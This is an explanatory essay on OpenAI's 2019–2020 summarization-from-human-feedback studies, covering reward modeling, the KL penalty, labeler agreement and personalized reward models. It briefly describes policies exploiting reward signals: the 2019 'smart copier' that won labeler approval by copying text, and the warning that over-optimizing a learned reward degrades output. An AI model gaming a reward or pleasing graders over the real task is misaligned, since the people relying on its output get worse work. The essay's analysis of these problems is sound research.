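# What summarization from human feedback revealed and concealed about reward learning

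## How a model learns to summarize from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI system toward a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. People compare the system's outputs and pick the ones they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and the system is then trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Developers have used RLHF mainly on language models, networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes RLHF as a powerful way to make these models easier to use and more effective, but one that remains poorly understood.

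Much of what people believe about learning from human comparisons comes from a single task, summarization. In 2019 and 2020, OpenAI trained language models to write short summaries that people preferred. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) tested the method on summaries and on continuations of book excerpts. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) covered only summaries, used models more than eight times as large, and involved far closer work with the people who compared the summaries.

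### Why summaries, and why not imitation

A summary is hard to grade by rule because two good summaries of the same post may share few words, and how much detail to keep is partly a matter of taste. But a reader who has the source can check the summary against it. Stiennon and colleagues say they chose summarization partly because it is subjective and has a long history in language research. Anyone can also catch an inaccurate summary of a news article by reading the article, and little harm follows if nobody does. The researchers expected later systems to make subtler and more dangerous mistakes, and before that happened they wanted a training method that aimed at what people want. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a researcher who joined OpenAI full-time in 2017 recalls that, before then, most machine-learning researchers thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human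 evaluations.

Researchers usually trained summarizers by imitation. They collected documents paired with human-written summaries, called reference summaries, and adjusted the model to make each word of the reference more probable given the document and the preceding words. Stiennon and colleagues saw several problems with this training objective. It does not distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from unimportant ones, such as choosing a different synonym. It also rewards the model for reproducing bad references along with good ones. Another problem is that the model always continues a human's words during training but continues its own in use, so early mistakes lead to later ones. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) discuss this last problem as "exposure bias" in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*.

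How bad the references could be depended on the dataset, and two datasets matter here.

The TL;DR dataset comes from Reddit, a discussion site whose users often end a long post with a short version marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). Völske, Potthast and colleagues (2017), in *TL;DR*, searched 286 million Reddit submissions and 1.6 billion comments for 33 spellings of the abbreviation, removed posts by bots, and split each remaining post at the marker. This gave 4 million pairs of text and TL;DR, but many of the TL;DRs are not summaries. One user described a half-assembled travel coffee kit and ended with a question, "What grinder would you recommend that fits in AeroPress?" Völske and colleagues looked for noun phrases shared by each text and its TL;DR, and could confirm only 966,430 pairs as true summaries, a figure they regard as a lower bound.

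Stiennon and colleagues filtered this material, keeping only top-level posts of at most 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) that came from forums a general reader could follow and included the poster's own summary of 24 to 48 tokens. This left 123,169 posts, about two thirds of them about relationships.

CNN/DM pairs news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* with the bullet-point highlights that the sites printed beside them. The version Paulus and colleagues used has 287,113 training articles. It was the field's standard benchmark, but it was flawed because news stories put the main points first. In *Neural Text Summarization* (2019), Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues had people mark the important sentences in 100 articles, and nearly 60% of the marks fell in the first third of the text. The best models of the day only slightly outscored lead-3, a rule that copies an article's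 first three sentences.

OpenAI's labelers, the contractors who judged the summaries, even preferred lead-3 to the highlights. Stiennon and colleagues suspected an error and read a sample of 143 judgments. In 20 of them, lead-3 had scored at least three points higher on a seven-point scale. Thirteen of those 20 highlights left out a key point, often because the writer assumed that the reader had seen the headline, and ten contained information found nowhere in the article. A model that imitated such highlights perfectly would learn to make up information. The researchers therefore trained on TL;DR and kept CNN/DM to test whether the training carried over.

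### ROUGE as a target

Chin-Yew Lin's *ROUGE* (2004) had already introduced a score that researchers could optimize if they wanted to reward good summaries directly instead of imitating references. ROUGE, short for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation, counts the words, word sequences and word pairs that a machine's summary shares with a human one. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order.

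The standard version of the word-overlap score counts only exact matches, so a good paraphrase loses points. It also doesn't compare the summary with the source. Kryściński and colleagues give the example of a news story about a teacher, Brady Olson, who tackled a student gunman. A model generated a summary in which Olson opened fire. Almost all the words in that false sentence would also belong in a true summary, so a count of shared words barely reflects who did what.

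ROUGE tracks human judgment better when ranking whole systems than when ranking individual summaries. *What Have We Achieved on Text Summarization?* (2020) gives a correlation of 0.78 between ROUGE-1 and human scores for whole systems, averaged over many summaries, but only 0.40 for individual summaries. The lower figure is the relevant one for training, since the reward is computed for one summary at a time. Even for whole systems, the higher figure overstates how reliable ROUGE is in practice. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) looked only at pairs of systems with similar automatic scores, which is the usual case in practice, and found a correlation near zero.

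Paulus and colleagues had already taken a network trained by imitation and continued its training with ROUGE-L as the reward. Its ROUGE-1 score on CNN/DM rose from 38.30 to 41.16, but human raters gave its readability 4.18 out of 10, against 6.76 for the imitation model. One of its summaries, of a report on a motor race, scored 50.00 to the imitation model's 41.58, yet ended with "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race." When Paulus and colleagues combined the imitation and ROUGE objectives, readability recovered to 7.04 and ROUGE-1 stayed above the imitation model's. A crude reward could still help, provided something else kept the language readable. OpenAI's method has a counterpart to the imitation objective.

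### The training loop

Stiennon and colleagues began with two language models of the GPT-3 type, one with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and one with 6.7 billion. They trained each by imitation on the filtered TL;DR posts. This produced the supervised baseline, which supplied the first summaries for people to judge, served as the starting point for everything trained later, and was the standard the finished models had to beat.

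The researchers then collected summaries of each post from several sources, including the supervised baseline, their latest improved model and the Reddit author's own TL;DR. Labelers saw these in pairs and chose the better summary in each. About 80 contractors took part, according to OpenAI's plain-language account. The use of comparisons instead of marks out of ten goes back to Ziegler and colleagues, who found in early trials that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores. The final dataset holds 64,832 comparisons, most of them judged by only one person.

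The reward model turns these choices into a score. It starts as a copy of the supervised baseline with one new output layer, which maps a post and a summary to a single number. Training then minimizes this loss:

$$\text{loss}(r_\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_0,\,y_1,\,i)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_i) - r_\theta(x,y_{1-i})\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the post, and $y_0$ and $y_1$ are the two summaries. The labeler preferred $y_i$ to $y_{1-i}$, where $i$ is 0 or 1. $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the reward that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to summary $y$ of post $x$. $D$ is the dataset of human judgments, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, which is the predicted probability that a person prefers $y_i$. The logarithm is natural.

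Suppose the reward model scores summary A 1.0 higher than summary B. Since $\sigma(1.0)$ is about 0.73, the model predicts a 73% chance that a labeler will choose A. If the labeler chooses A, the loss is $-\log 0.73$, or 0.31. If the labeler chooses B, the loss is $-\log 0.27$, or 1.31. Training then shifts the parameters a little, widening the gap between the two rewards if the labeler chose A and narrowing it if the labeler chose B, with a push nearly three times as strong in the second case. If 73 labelers in 100 would pick A, the average loss is lowest when the gap is about 1.0. The gap therefore reflects what share of labelers would prefer A, and does not directly measure how much better A is. A trivial advantage that everybody notices produces a larger gap than a serious one that divides people.

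Because the loss contains only differences between rewards, adding the same constant to every reward would not change it. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the reference summaries averaged 0. In the public reviews of *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, one reviewer was puzzled that a model that sees one summary at a time could predict which of two is better. The model scores each summary separately, and the formula compares them by subtracting one score from the other.

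Reward gaps between real summaries were often smaller than 1.0. The researchers had labelers improve summaries with minimal edits and measured how the reward changed. One summary of a story about unreturned love said that the writer didn't like the girl. When a labeler corrected it to say that the writer "still" liked her, the reward rose by 0.64. In a summary of a story about a smashed phone, a labeler changed the ending from losing a good "friend" to losing a good "phone". The reward fell by 0.64, which corresponds to a predicted 35% chance that a person would prefer the corrected version.

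The last stage trains the policy, the language model that writes the summaries. It too starts as a copy of the supervised baseline. The policy writes a summary of a post, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes summaries that score better than expected more probable and the others less so, in small steps. The full reward is

$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

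The first term is the reward model's score. In the second, $\pi^{\text{RL}}_\phi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\phi$, writes summary $y$ for post $x$, and $\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) baseline writes the same summary. The coefficient $\beta$, which was 0.05 in the main runs, sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the baseline. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own summaries is the KL divergence between policy and baseline, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

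This penalty discourages the policy from settling on one kind of output, and it keeps the summaries close to the ones the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful. At the end of the 6.7-billion-parameter run, the KL divergence was 14, so the penalty reduced the policy's reward by 0.7 points on average. At that divergence, a typical summary is about a million times more likely under the policy than under the baseline, but over a summary of some 40 tokens this is a factor of only about 1.4 per token.

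The penalty is weaker than it looks. Ziegler and colleagues give the form of the ideal policy for a reward of this kind:

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}$$

If the baseline is equally likely to write two summaries and their rewards differ by 1.0, labelers would favor the higher-scoring one by odds of about 2.7 to 1. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the ideal policy favors it by $e^{20}$ to 1, or almost 500 million to 1. The ideal policy therefore turns a moderate majority among labelers into near certainty, and it amplifies any error in the reward model in the same way. Real training stops well short of this ideal. On a simpler test task, Ziegler and colleagues still measured a significant gap between the trained and ideal policies after two million training samples.

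Reinforcement learning needs no reference summaries, so Stiennon and colleagues could draw posts for this stage from a larger pool of 287,790. They ran a million rounds of writing and scoring, which for the larger model took about as much computing as one GPU does in 320 days. In principle, people then compare summaries from the new policy, and the reward model trains again on all the comparisons so far. The researchers admit that their cycles were irregular. They changed procedures as the labels accumulated and chose which models to sample from by what seemed best at the time.

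### The headline result

Stiennon and colleagues measured each model by how often labelers preferred its summary to the Reddit author's own. The policy with 1.3 billion parameters won 61% of the time, while a model ten times its size trained only by imitation won 43%. The policy with 6.7 billion parameters won about 70%, though part of its lead came from writing longer summaries. On a seven-point scale, labelers gave its summaries a perfect overall score 45% of the time, against 20% for the supervised baseline of the same size and 23% for the Reddit authors' summaries.

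One of the shorter examples shows how the two models' summaries differ. In it, a 20-year-old asks for tips before his first-ever date, a bicycle trip to the beach with someone he met at a festival. The supervised baseline's summary includes the beach and the question of what to bring but omits that this is his first date. The feedback model's summary includes the first date, the cycling, the request for tips and his nerves.

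Reddit users write their TL;DRs quickly, and OpenAI cautions that beating them probably does not amount to human-level summarizing. The comparisons also took thousands of hours of paid work, while the imitation models learned from whatever Reddit users had written. Stiennon and colleagues concede that a fair test would have spent a similar amount of labeler time on writing high-quality summaries to imitate, which they judged too expensive. The 61% and 43% therefore show that feedback beat imitation of the available data, with a model a tenth the size, but not that comparing summaries is a better use of people's time than writing them.

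### Four conclusions

The NeurIPS reviewers agreed that the technique was not new, and several thought the results notable all the same. The experiment has remained a reference point. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) rebuilds the TL;DR training procedure with complete public code. Over the years people have drawn four general conclusions from the work:

1. A network can learn human preferences well enough that training on them beats imitating human examples.
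2. The learned reward carries over to new kinds of material.
3. Optimizing the learned reward too hard makes the output worse.
4. Careful work with labelers cures the problem of poor labels.

The headline preference rates support the claim about imitation, with the reservation about unequal effort. The evidence for carry-over is that the policy summarized news articles well, even though all the human comparisons and all the reinforcement learning used Reddit posts. The general text on which the language models first trained had included news, however. The reviewers interpreted the result differently. One thought it suggested that preferences transfer better than supervised examples do, while another took the same experiments as proof that training on the new domain is still necessary.

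Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats the warning about optimization as a core lesson of the field. *Lecture 9* of the accompanying course describes the usual pattern, in which the training reward keeps rising while other measures of quality peak and then decline.

The belief about labelers rests on a contrast between the two OpenAI studies. In 2019 labelers preferred the best model's TL;DR summaries to the human-written ones 96% of the time, but Ziegler and colleagues did not believe the result. Their model, which they called a "smart copier", lifted whole sentences from the post, and the labelers seem to have rewarded copying because it is quick to check. For the 2020 study the researchers trained the labelers themselves, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and kept measuring how often labelers and researchers agreed. The 2020 models copied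 less. But they were also larger, and the policy started from a supervised baseline, which in the 2019 experiments had by itself cut the copying of whole TL;DR sentences from 71% to 6%. Comparing the two studies therefore cannot show how much each change reduced the copying.

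## What the labelers judged and how often they disagreed

The belief that careful work with labelers fixes poor labels began after labelers in 2019 consistently chose summaries that the researchers thought were poor.

In short instructions, Ziegler and colleagues told labelers that a good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, and that a bad one included information that wasn't in the text. The instructions didn't mention copying. Labelers preferred the resulting "smart copier" 80% of the time to a second policy that started from the supervised baseline and paraphrased.

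The labelers' preference for copied text was partly sound, because the copied summaries were usually accurate. The researchers checked 30 TL;DR summaries from each model for statements that the post didn't support. They found 26 accurate summaries from the copying model but only 11 from the paraphrasing one, which often swapped names or merged sentences wrongly.

Accuracy is a weaker explanation for the human summaries' poor results. On 97% of posts, labelers preferred lead-3, which copies the first three sentences, to the Reddit author's own TL;DR. Yet one post in eight opened with a word like "hi", "ok" or "so", and the first three sentences rarely contain the whole story. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that there was a "mismatch" between the quality they wanted and the quality labelers judged, and that labelers had probably taken the shortcut of quickly checking for copying.

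The quality checks were poorly suited to catching labelers who relied on a shortcut. Scale AI, the company that supplied the labelers, collected test questions on which several trusted labelers agreed, mixed them into ordinary work, and removed freelancers who failed them. These questions measured agreement with other labelers, so if the trusted labelers used the same shortcut, freelancers who used it would pass. Labels also arrived while the model was training, so by the time Scale identified a poor worker, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers.

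### The new procedure

For the 2020 study, Stiennon and colleagues first compared many summaries themselves, discussed their disagreements with a few early labelers, and then wrote instructions for everyone else. New labelers completed paid training on a shared set of comparisons. On some of these, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the people who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough, and later fired the weakest performers. They collected labels in large batches, which left time for checks between rounds of training.

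The researchers also changed the order of reading, so that labelers read the summaries before the post and wrote down what each seemed to mean, a step called a "naive interpretation". Someone who already knows the story easily misses an ambiguous phrase. The researchers wanted to know how well a summary conveys the post to someone who reads nothing else, and the new order briefly put labelers in that position. Stiennon and colleagues say they found the step helpful, but they don't report a test of it.

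The labeler then read the post and marked a 9-point scale from confidence in one summary to confidence in the other. The reward model's loss uses only which summary the labeler preferred. The researchers used the confidence ratings to select validation data. For each labeler, they found the confidence level above which they expected the labeler to agree with the researchers' own choices 80% of the time, and they compared candidate reward models only on labels above that level. They kept the less confident labels in the training data because removing them made the reward model less accurate. Leaving out the labelers who agreed least with others didn't help either.

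The new instructions listed six qualities, roughly in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. Accuracy ranked below capturing the essence of the post and being easy to read. Labelers learned from practice and feedback how to trade one quality off against another.

There is some evidence that this work changed what labelers rewarded. The 2019 labelers overwhelmingly preferred extracts copied from the opening of a post to the posters' own TL;DRs, while the 2020 labelers rated such extracts from TL;DR posts poorly. Better language models can't explain this reversal, because copying the opening of a post is the same rule in any year. In one 2020 example, a woman's boyfriend neglects his studies and their relationship for a video game, but the first two sentences of her post say only that they have been dating for a year and that it has been great. A labeler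 gave this extract 7 out of 7 for accuracy, 1 for coverage and 2 overall, and gave the woman's own TL;DR 7 overall. The two studies filtered their posts differently, and the 2020 scores are ratings instead of head-to-head choices, so this is not a controlled comparison.

### How often two people chose the same summary

The 2019 labelers picked the best of four summaries, so two people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time. The 2020 labelers picked the better of two, which raises chance agreement to 50%. To compare the studies' agreement rates, one can subtract chance agreement from each observed rate and divide by 100% minus chance agreement. The result is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement.

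| Study | Who agreed with whom | Summaries compared | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Labeler and labeler | Four from the original language model | 46% ± 2% | 0.28 |
| | Researcher and labeler | Same | 38% ± 5% | 0.17 |
| | Researcher and researcher | Same | 61% ± 5% | 0.48 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labeler and researcher | Two from the 1.3B supervised baseline | 77% ± 2% | 0.54 |
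| | Researcher and researcher | Same | 73% ± 4% | 0.46 |
| | Labeler and labeler | Pairs in the training data | 72% | 0.44 |
| | Labeler and labeler | Two from the 6.7B supervised baseline | 70.8% ± 2.6% | 0.42 |
| | Labeler and labeler | Two from the 6.7B trained policy | 60.4% ± 5.9% | 0.21 |

In the 2019 figures, labelers agreed with each other more often than with the researchers, as one would expect if the labelers shared a shortcut. But the evidence is weak, because the margins of error nearly overlap and the paper gives two rates of agreement between researchers and labelers, 46% in the main text and 38% in the appendix.

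By 2020, labelers agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other. The labelers' rate was four points higher, which is within the margin of error. It was high partly because labelers had to agree with the researchers to keep the job. Even so, the labelers had learned the researchers' standard about as well as the researchers shared it. The researchers agreed with each other on only about 65% of the hardest pairs and 80% of the easiest, and reached about 95% only on comparisons they had discussed.

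The lowest figure in the table, 60.4%, comes from pairs of summaries written by the final policy. Its margin of error is too wide for this figure alone to establish a drop from the supervised baseline's 70.8%. But researchers, too, agreed least when both summaries came from a single trained policy.

Labelers agree less as summaries improve because a better model makes fewer gross mistakes. Its two summaries differ mainly in which details they keep, whereas a weak model often produces one that is obviously worse. Gooding and Mansoor (2023) argue in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that agreement depends heavily on the difference in quality between the two summaries. In one of their two examples from OpenAI's data, both summaries ask whether to revisit childhood places on a road trip or see new ones, and 22 labelers split 11 to 11. In the second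 example, one summary explains that the writer is dating a married man who has separated from his wife but still lives with her. The other summary omits the separation and garbles the part about the writer's friends, and all 22 labelers chose the first.

Some arithmetic shows the size of the effect. Suppose that in every pair a share $p$ of labelers favors the same summary. Two randomly chosen labelers then agree with probability

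$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

Agreement of 72% corresponds to a $p$ of about 5/6, and agreement of 60.4% to a $p$ of about 0.73. In the reward model's units, the typical gap between two summaries shrinks from 1.6 to 1.0. Real pairs vary, but in general, as the policy improves, each comparison gives less information about which summary is better.

### One label or three

The obvious remedy for unreliable labels is to collect several and take a vote. Where enough labelers had judged the same training pairs, Stiennon and colleagues found that the most common choice among three agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, up from 72% for a single labeler. The 77% is close to the expected rate. If five labelers in six favor the same summary, a majority of three picks it 93% of the time and agrees with one more randomly chosen person 78% of the time.

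Collecting three labels for every pair takes as much work as collecting one label for three times as many pairs. The researchers usually chose one label per pair so they could cover as many pairs as possible. To measure agreement, they also gave each labeler a shared set of questions, which made up 10–20% of the work. Single labels are unbiased, because if 60% of people would choose summary A, then 60% of single labels for such pairs will favor A, and a reward model that sees many similar pairs can recover the proportion. But a single label looks the same whether everybody or barely half of people would have given it, so most of the dataset can't show which comparisons people would have disagreed about.

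Comparisons with disputed labels are poor training data alone but useful in a mixture, so a developer has reason to keep them rather than train only on unanimous pairs. Gooding and Mansoor trained 13-billion-parameter reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons from OpenAI's data: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with the range of agreement found in the full data, and one chosen at random. On 1,267 held-out comparisons, the model trained on the full range of agreement was the most accurate, and the low-agreement model was clearly the worst.

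The models trained on these sets also learned different things. Gooding and Mansoor compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries, using rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match perfectly. The high-agreement model's scores had a correlation of 0.75 with ratings of factual consistency and 0.35 with ratings of coherence. The mixed model's correlations were 0.35 and 0.54, and it was also better at recognizing summaries with the important content. This suggests that labelers agree most readily about plain errors and disagree more about selection and structure. The sets were small, so the exact numbers are less reliable than the pattern.

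### Four votes to three

Stiennon and colleagues print one disputed comparison in full. The post is about an engaged woman who has to look for a wedding dress on Friday with her future mother-in-law. Her own mother left when she was 14, and she fears that she will break down in the shop and seem ungrateful to her future mother-in-law. She also has trouble with her bridal party because her best friend lives far away and her sister feels entitled to be maid of honor.

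According to Summary A, the poster is unsure whether to try on dresses and whether her bridal party can get things done. Summary B includes only her prediction that she will turn into a "blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law. The researchers judged A inaccurate, since she never says she is unsure about trying on dresses. They judged B entirely accurate but too narrow to convey the gist of the post. Four labelers chose A and three chose B. Both summaries came from a supervised baseline, and the researchers picked the pair from ten disputed ones because it clearly showed a conflict between accuracy and coverage.

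Most training pairs had one label, so suppose that this one did too. The label favors A with probability 4/7 and B with probability 3/7. Let $\Delta$ be the reward of A minus the reward of B. If the label favors A, the loss for the pair is $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, which keeps falling as $\Delta$ grows, so only the brief training and the influence of other examples limit the gap. If the label favors B, the loss instead keeps falling as $\Delta$ decreases. Whether the reward model learns from this pair to favor the accurate summary or the inaccurate one depends on which labeler happened to receive the question.

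With all seven labels, the average loss is

$$L(\Delta) = -\tfrac{4}{7}\log\sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac{3}{7}\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives $\sigma(\Delta) = 4/7$, so the best gap is

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{4/7}{3/7} = \ln\frac{4}{3} \approx 0.29.$$

A reward model that fits the seven votes perfectly therefore prefers the inaccurate summary by a modest margin. Optimization then magnifies that margin. If the baseline was equally likely to write either summary, the ideal policy described in the previous section, with a KL coefficient of 0.05, favors A by odds of $e^{0.29/0.05}$, or about 315 to 1, even though three of the seven labelers preferred the other summary.

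Seven votes are also a small sample. If 60% of all possible labelers preferred B, a group of seven would still give A a majority 29% of the time. More votes would show which summary is more popular, but not why people disagree. One of the four may have skimmed the post. Another may have thought "doubts" was a fair word for dread. Someone else may have noticed the error and still preferred the summary because it included both of the woman's worries, which the instructions allowed by placing essence above accuracy. Averaging more votes removes the effect of careless mistakes, and discussion might resolve a factual dispute over a word. But a settled view about how much accuracy should count reflects a real difference in what people value, not an error that more votes could correct.

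An agreement rate combines all of these. To separate them, researchers would have to ask the same person the same question again later, or ask people for their reasons. Without such answers, they can still read the disputed pairs and judge the likely causes themselves. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) did this with samples from two preference datasets and found recurring causes other than labeler mistakes, including the preferred amount of detail, the format of the answer, matters of taste, and when a model should refuse a request.

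### Reliable judgments of the wrong thing

Agreement measures reliability (whether another judge would give the same answer), not validity (whether the answer concerns the intended quality). The labelers of 2019 could agree that copied sentences were better and still not be judging what the researchers meant by a good summary. In 2020 the researchers defined the goal as good summaries "according to our judgments", so they tested validity by how often labelers agreed with them. That test can't reveal a fault that researchers and labelers shared. Ziegler and colleagues had already warned that when the same group of people trains and evaluates a model, the evaluation shows only that training fitted the model to their judgments.

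An experiment outside OpenAI shows how far the form of the question can change the verdict. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, had workers judge summaries of 100 CNN/DM articles by 12 systems under four protocols:

- **Prior:** rate the summary from 1 to 5 without seeing the article.
- **Reference-free:** read the article and rate how well the summary covers its important information.
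- **Reference-based:** rate how closely the summary's content matches the reference summary's.
- **Atomic content units:** check which individual facts from the reference summary appear in the system's summary.

The paper then compared how each protocol scored the 12 systems. A correlation of 1 means two protocols' scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

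| | Prior | Reference-free | Reference-based | Atomic content units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | – | 0.926 | −0.061 | 0.048 |
| Reference-free | 0.926 | – | −0.247 | −0.093 |
| Reference-based | −0.061 | −0.247 | – | 0.762 |

Workers gave systems almost the same scores before and after reading the source article, and both sets of scores rose with summary length. Scores from the two protocols meant to measure important content, one with a reference summary and one without, were slightly negatively correlated.

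The pattern also held for individuals. For four workers who had each judged about 20 examples, Liu and colleagues tried to predict the scores a worker gave after reading the article. The worker's own earlier scores, given without the article, had a correlation of 0.404 with these scores, compared with 0.188 for other workers' scores given with the article. A worker's general preferences were therefore a better predictor than other people's opinions of the same summary and article.

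Large language models benefited when annotators judged summaries without comparing them to a reference. In a separate comparison, GPT-3 scored highest of any system, with 3.72 when annotators didn't see the article and 3.76 when they did. The human reference summaries scored lowest, with 2.85 and 2.94. GPT-3 came last when annotators compared summaries with the references. Liu and colleagues warn that models trained on human feedback may overfit unconstrained judgments, learning what pleases annotators in general rather than what the task requires.

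OpenAI's labelers used an unconstrained protocol in this sense, since they compared summaries with the post and had no reference summary as a standard. How far the warning applies to them is uncertain, because they had long training, while Liu and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The correlations also rest on only 12 systems. A general preference is not always a bias, because a clear and informative summary deserves some credit even before anyone reads the article. The reference-based scores also reflect the omissions and inventions in CNN/DM's highlights. The experiment shows that the two kinds of judgment measure different things, but it doesn't prove that either measures quality.

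### Smaller questions, higher agreement

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues suggested less ambiguous tasks to reduce disagreement, such as describing a problem with a summary or suggesting a correction. Asking which of several flawed summaries is best forces each labeler to weigh one defect against another, and two people who both recognize every defect may still weigh them differently.

Atomic content units apply the same idea to coverage. A unit is a single fact, written with just enough context to make sense. Liu and colleagues wrote the units from reference summaries themselves, and workers then decided, for each unit, whether it was present in a system's summary. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of units and $\mathcal{A}_s$ the subset that summary $s$ contains, the score is

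$$f(s,\mathcal{A}) = \frac{|\mathcal{A}_s|}{|\mathcal{A}|}.$$

One CNN/DM reference in the 2019 study is about a solar-powered plane. It might yield four units: the plane is stuck in China, it is trying to fly around the world, it would be the first to do so without fuel, and the attempt is meant to prove the power of renewable energy. A model's summary that mentions only two weeks of bad weather in China contains one of the four and scores 0.25. Another that says the plane is grounded in China and aims to promote renewable energy contains two and scores 0.5.

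Workers agreed far more often on these questions. Liu and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected scale on which 1 means perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.75 for the units, compared with 0.35 for the prior ratings, 0.22 for the reference-free ratings and 0.27 for the reference-based ratings. The protocol also distinguished similar systems more reliably than the reference-based ratings did.

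Much of the subjectivity remains, but it now lies with the people who write the reference and divide it into units. Their choices apply to every system. All units count equally, so a trivial fact is worth as much as the main event. The score measures only how many of the reference's facts appear in the summary, so a system loses nothing for adding a false statement. (A second version of the score penalizes summaries longer than the reference, whether or not the extra words are true.) Liu and colleagues note that high agreement doesn't guarantee correctness. Their protocol dependably measures something narrower than what OpenAI's labelers judged, and somebody still has to decide how to weigh coverage against accuracy.

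### Modeling disagreement instead of averaging it

Another approach keeps the question the same but models the labelers differently. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes a group of them that treат disagreement as systematic variation between annotators rather than noise around one hidden true answer. Researchers have applied both views to OpenAI's comparisons, which record who made each choice.

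*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) stays close to the noise view. It fits the entire public release, about 177,000 comparisons, with one hidden quality for each summary and one sensitivity for each labeler. The more sensitive a labeler is, the more reliably they pick the better summary, even when the difference in quality is small. The model also allows for a tendency to favor whichever summary appears first, but it assumes that all labelers have the same underlying taste.

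Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, let tastes differ. Their reward model gives each summary several scores instead of one, and each person has a set of weights that add up to 1:

$$r_i(x,y) = \mathbf{w}_i^{\top}\mathbf{R}_\phi(x,y).$$

Here $\mathbf{R}_\phi(x,y)$ is the list of scores for output $y$ on input $x$, which everybody shares, and $\mathbf{w}_i$ holds person $i$'s weights. Suppose that in the wedding-dress pair one score tracked coverage and the other accuracy, and that A scored 1 point higher than B on coverage and 1 point lower on accuracy. A labeler with weights of 0.7 for coverage and 0.3 for accuracy would prefer A by 0.4, and one with the weights reversed would prefer B by 0.4. A single reward for both labelers would have a gap of 0, even though each has a clear preference. In practice the scores come from the data and have no such names. For a new person, Bose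 and colleagues keep the shared scores fixed and learn only the few weights, so a handful of comparisons is enough to start. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) builds on this design by separating what users have in common from where they differ.

Whether any of this improves on a single reward for everybody depends on how much labelers consistently disagree. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, measured disagreement among the five most prolific TL;DR labelers. At least one of the five dissented on 49% of pairs, but each sided with the majority on 81–87% of pairs, so a reward model that predicted the majority perfectly would already be right about each labeler more than 80% of the time.

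The remaining 13–19% is an upper limit on what personal models could gain, and some of it is surely error. Dong and colleagues could not tell how much, because the data don't show how often a labeler would repeat the same choice. They doubt that human consistency exceeds 0.9 in general. If that holds here, personal models could improve on a perfect model of the majority by between 3 and 9 percentage points. OpenAI had also chosen and trained these labelers to apply one standard, which would remove much of the difference that personal models are meant to capture.

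Personal models can still help on this data. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PerSPL*, start with a few comparisons labeled by one person and use the model, as it develops, to derive more training signals from unlabeled summaries. Across four benchmarks, including Reddit TL;DR, their method had the highest average accuracy of the eight they compared, both for people in the training data and for new ones. But most of the other methods were also personal models, so the result shows more about how the methods rank than about how much they improve on a good shared reward. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) divided workers into groups and found that a reward model trained for one group fitted that group better. It did not test whether policies trained on those rewards would write text that the groups preferred.

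The benefit is clearer where people differ more. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports its largest gains on a safety dataset whose diverse annotators often disagreed. On politeness and toxicity, its method did about as well as existing ones. Dong and colleagues found that methods differed by up to 36% when users strongly disagreed. They also found that adapting a reward model to individuals lowered its scores on safety and reasoning tests by as much as 20%.

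A developer who wants one policy for everyone can represent disagreement among labelers without building a model for each person. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) predicts a distribution of rewards for each output. The paper reports that human scores often form separate clusters instead of scattering around an average, and that the predicted distributions had several peaks more often when people were divided. For the wedding-dress pair, where an ordinary reward model gives only a gap of 0.29, such a model could in principle flag the choice as contested. The developer would still have to decide which summary the policy should write.

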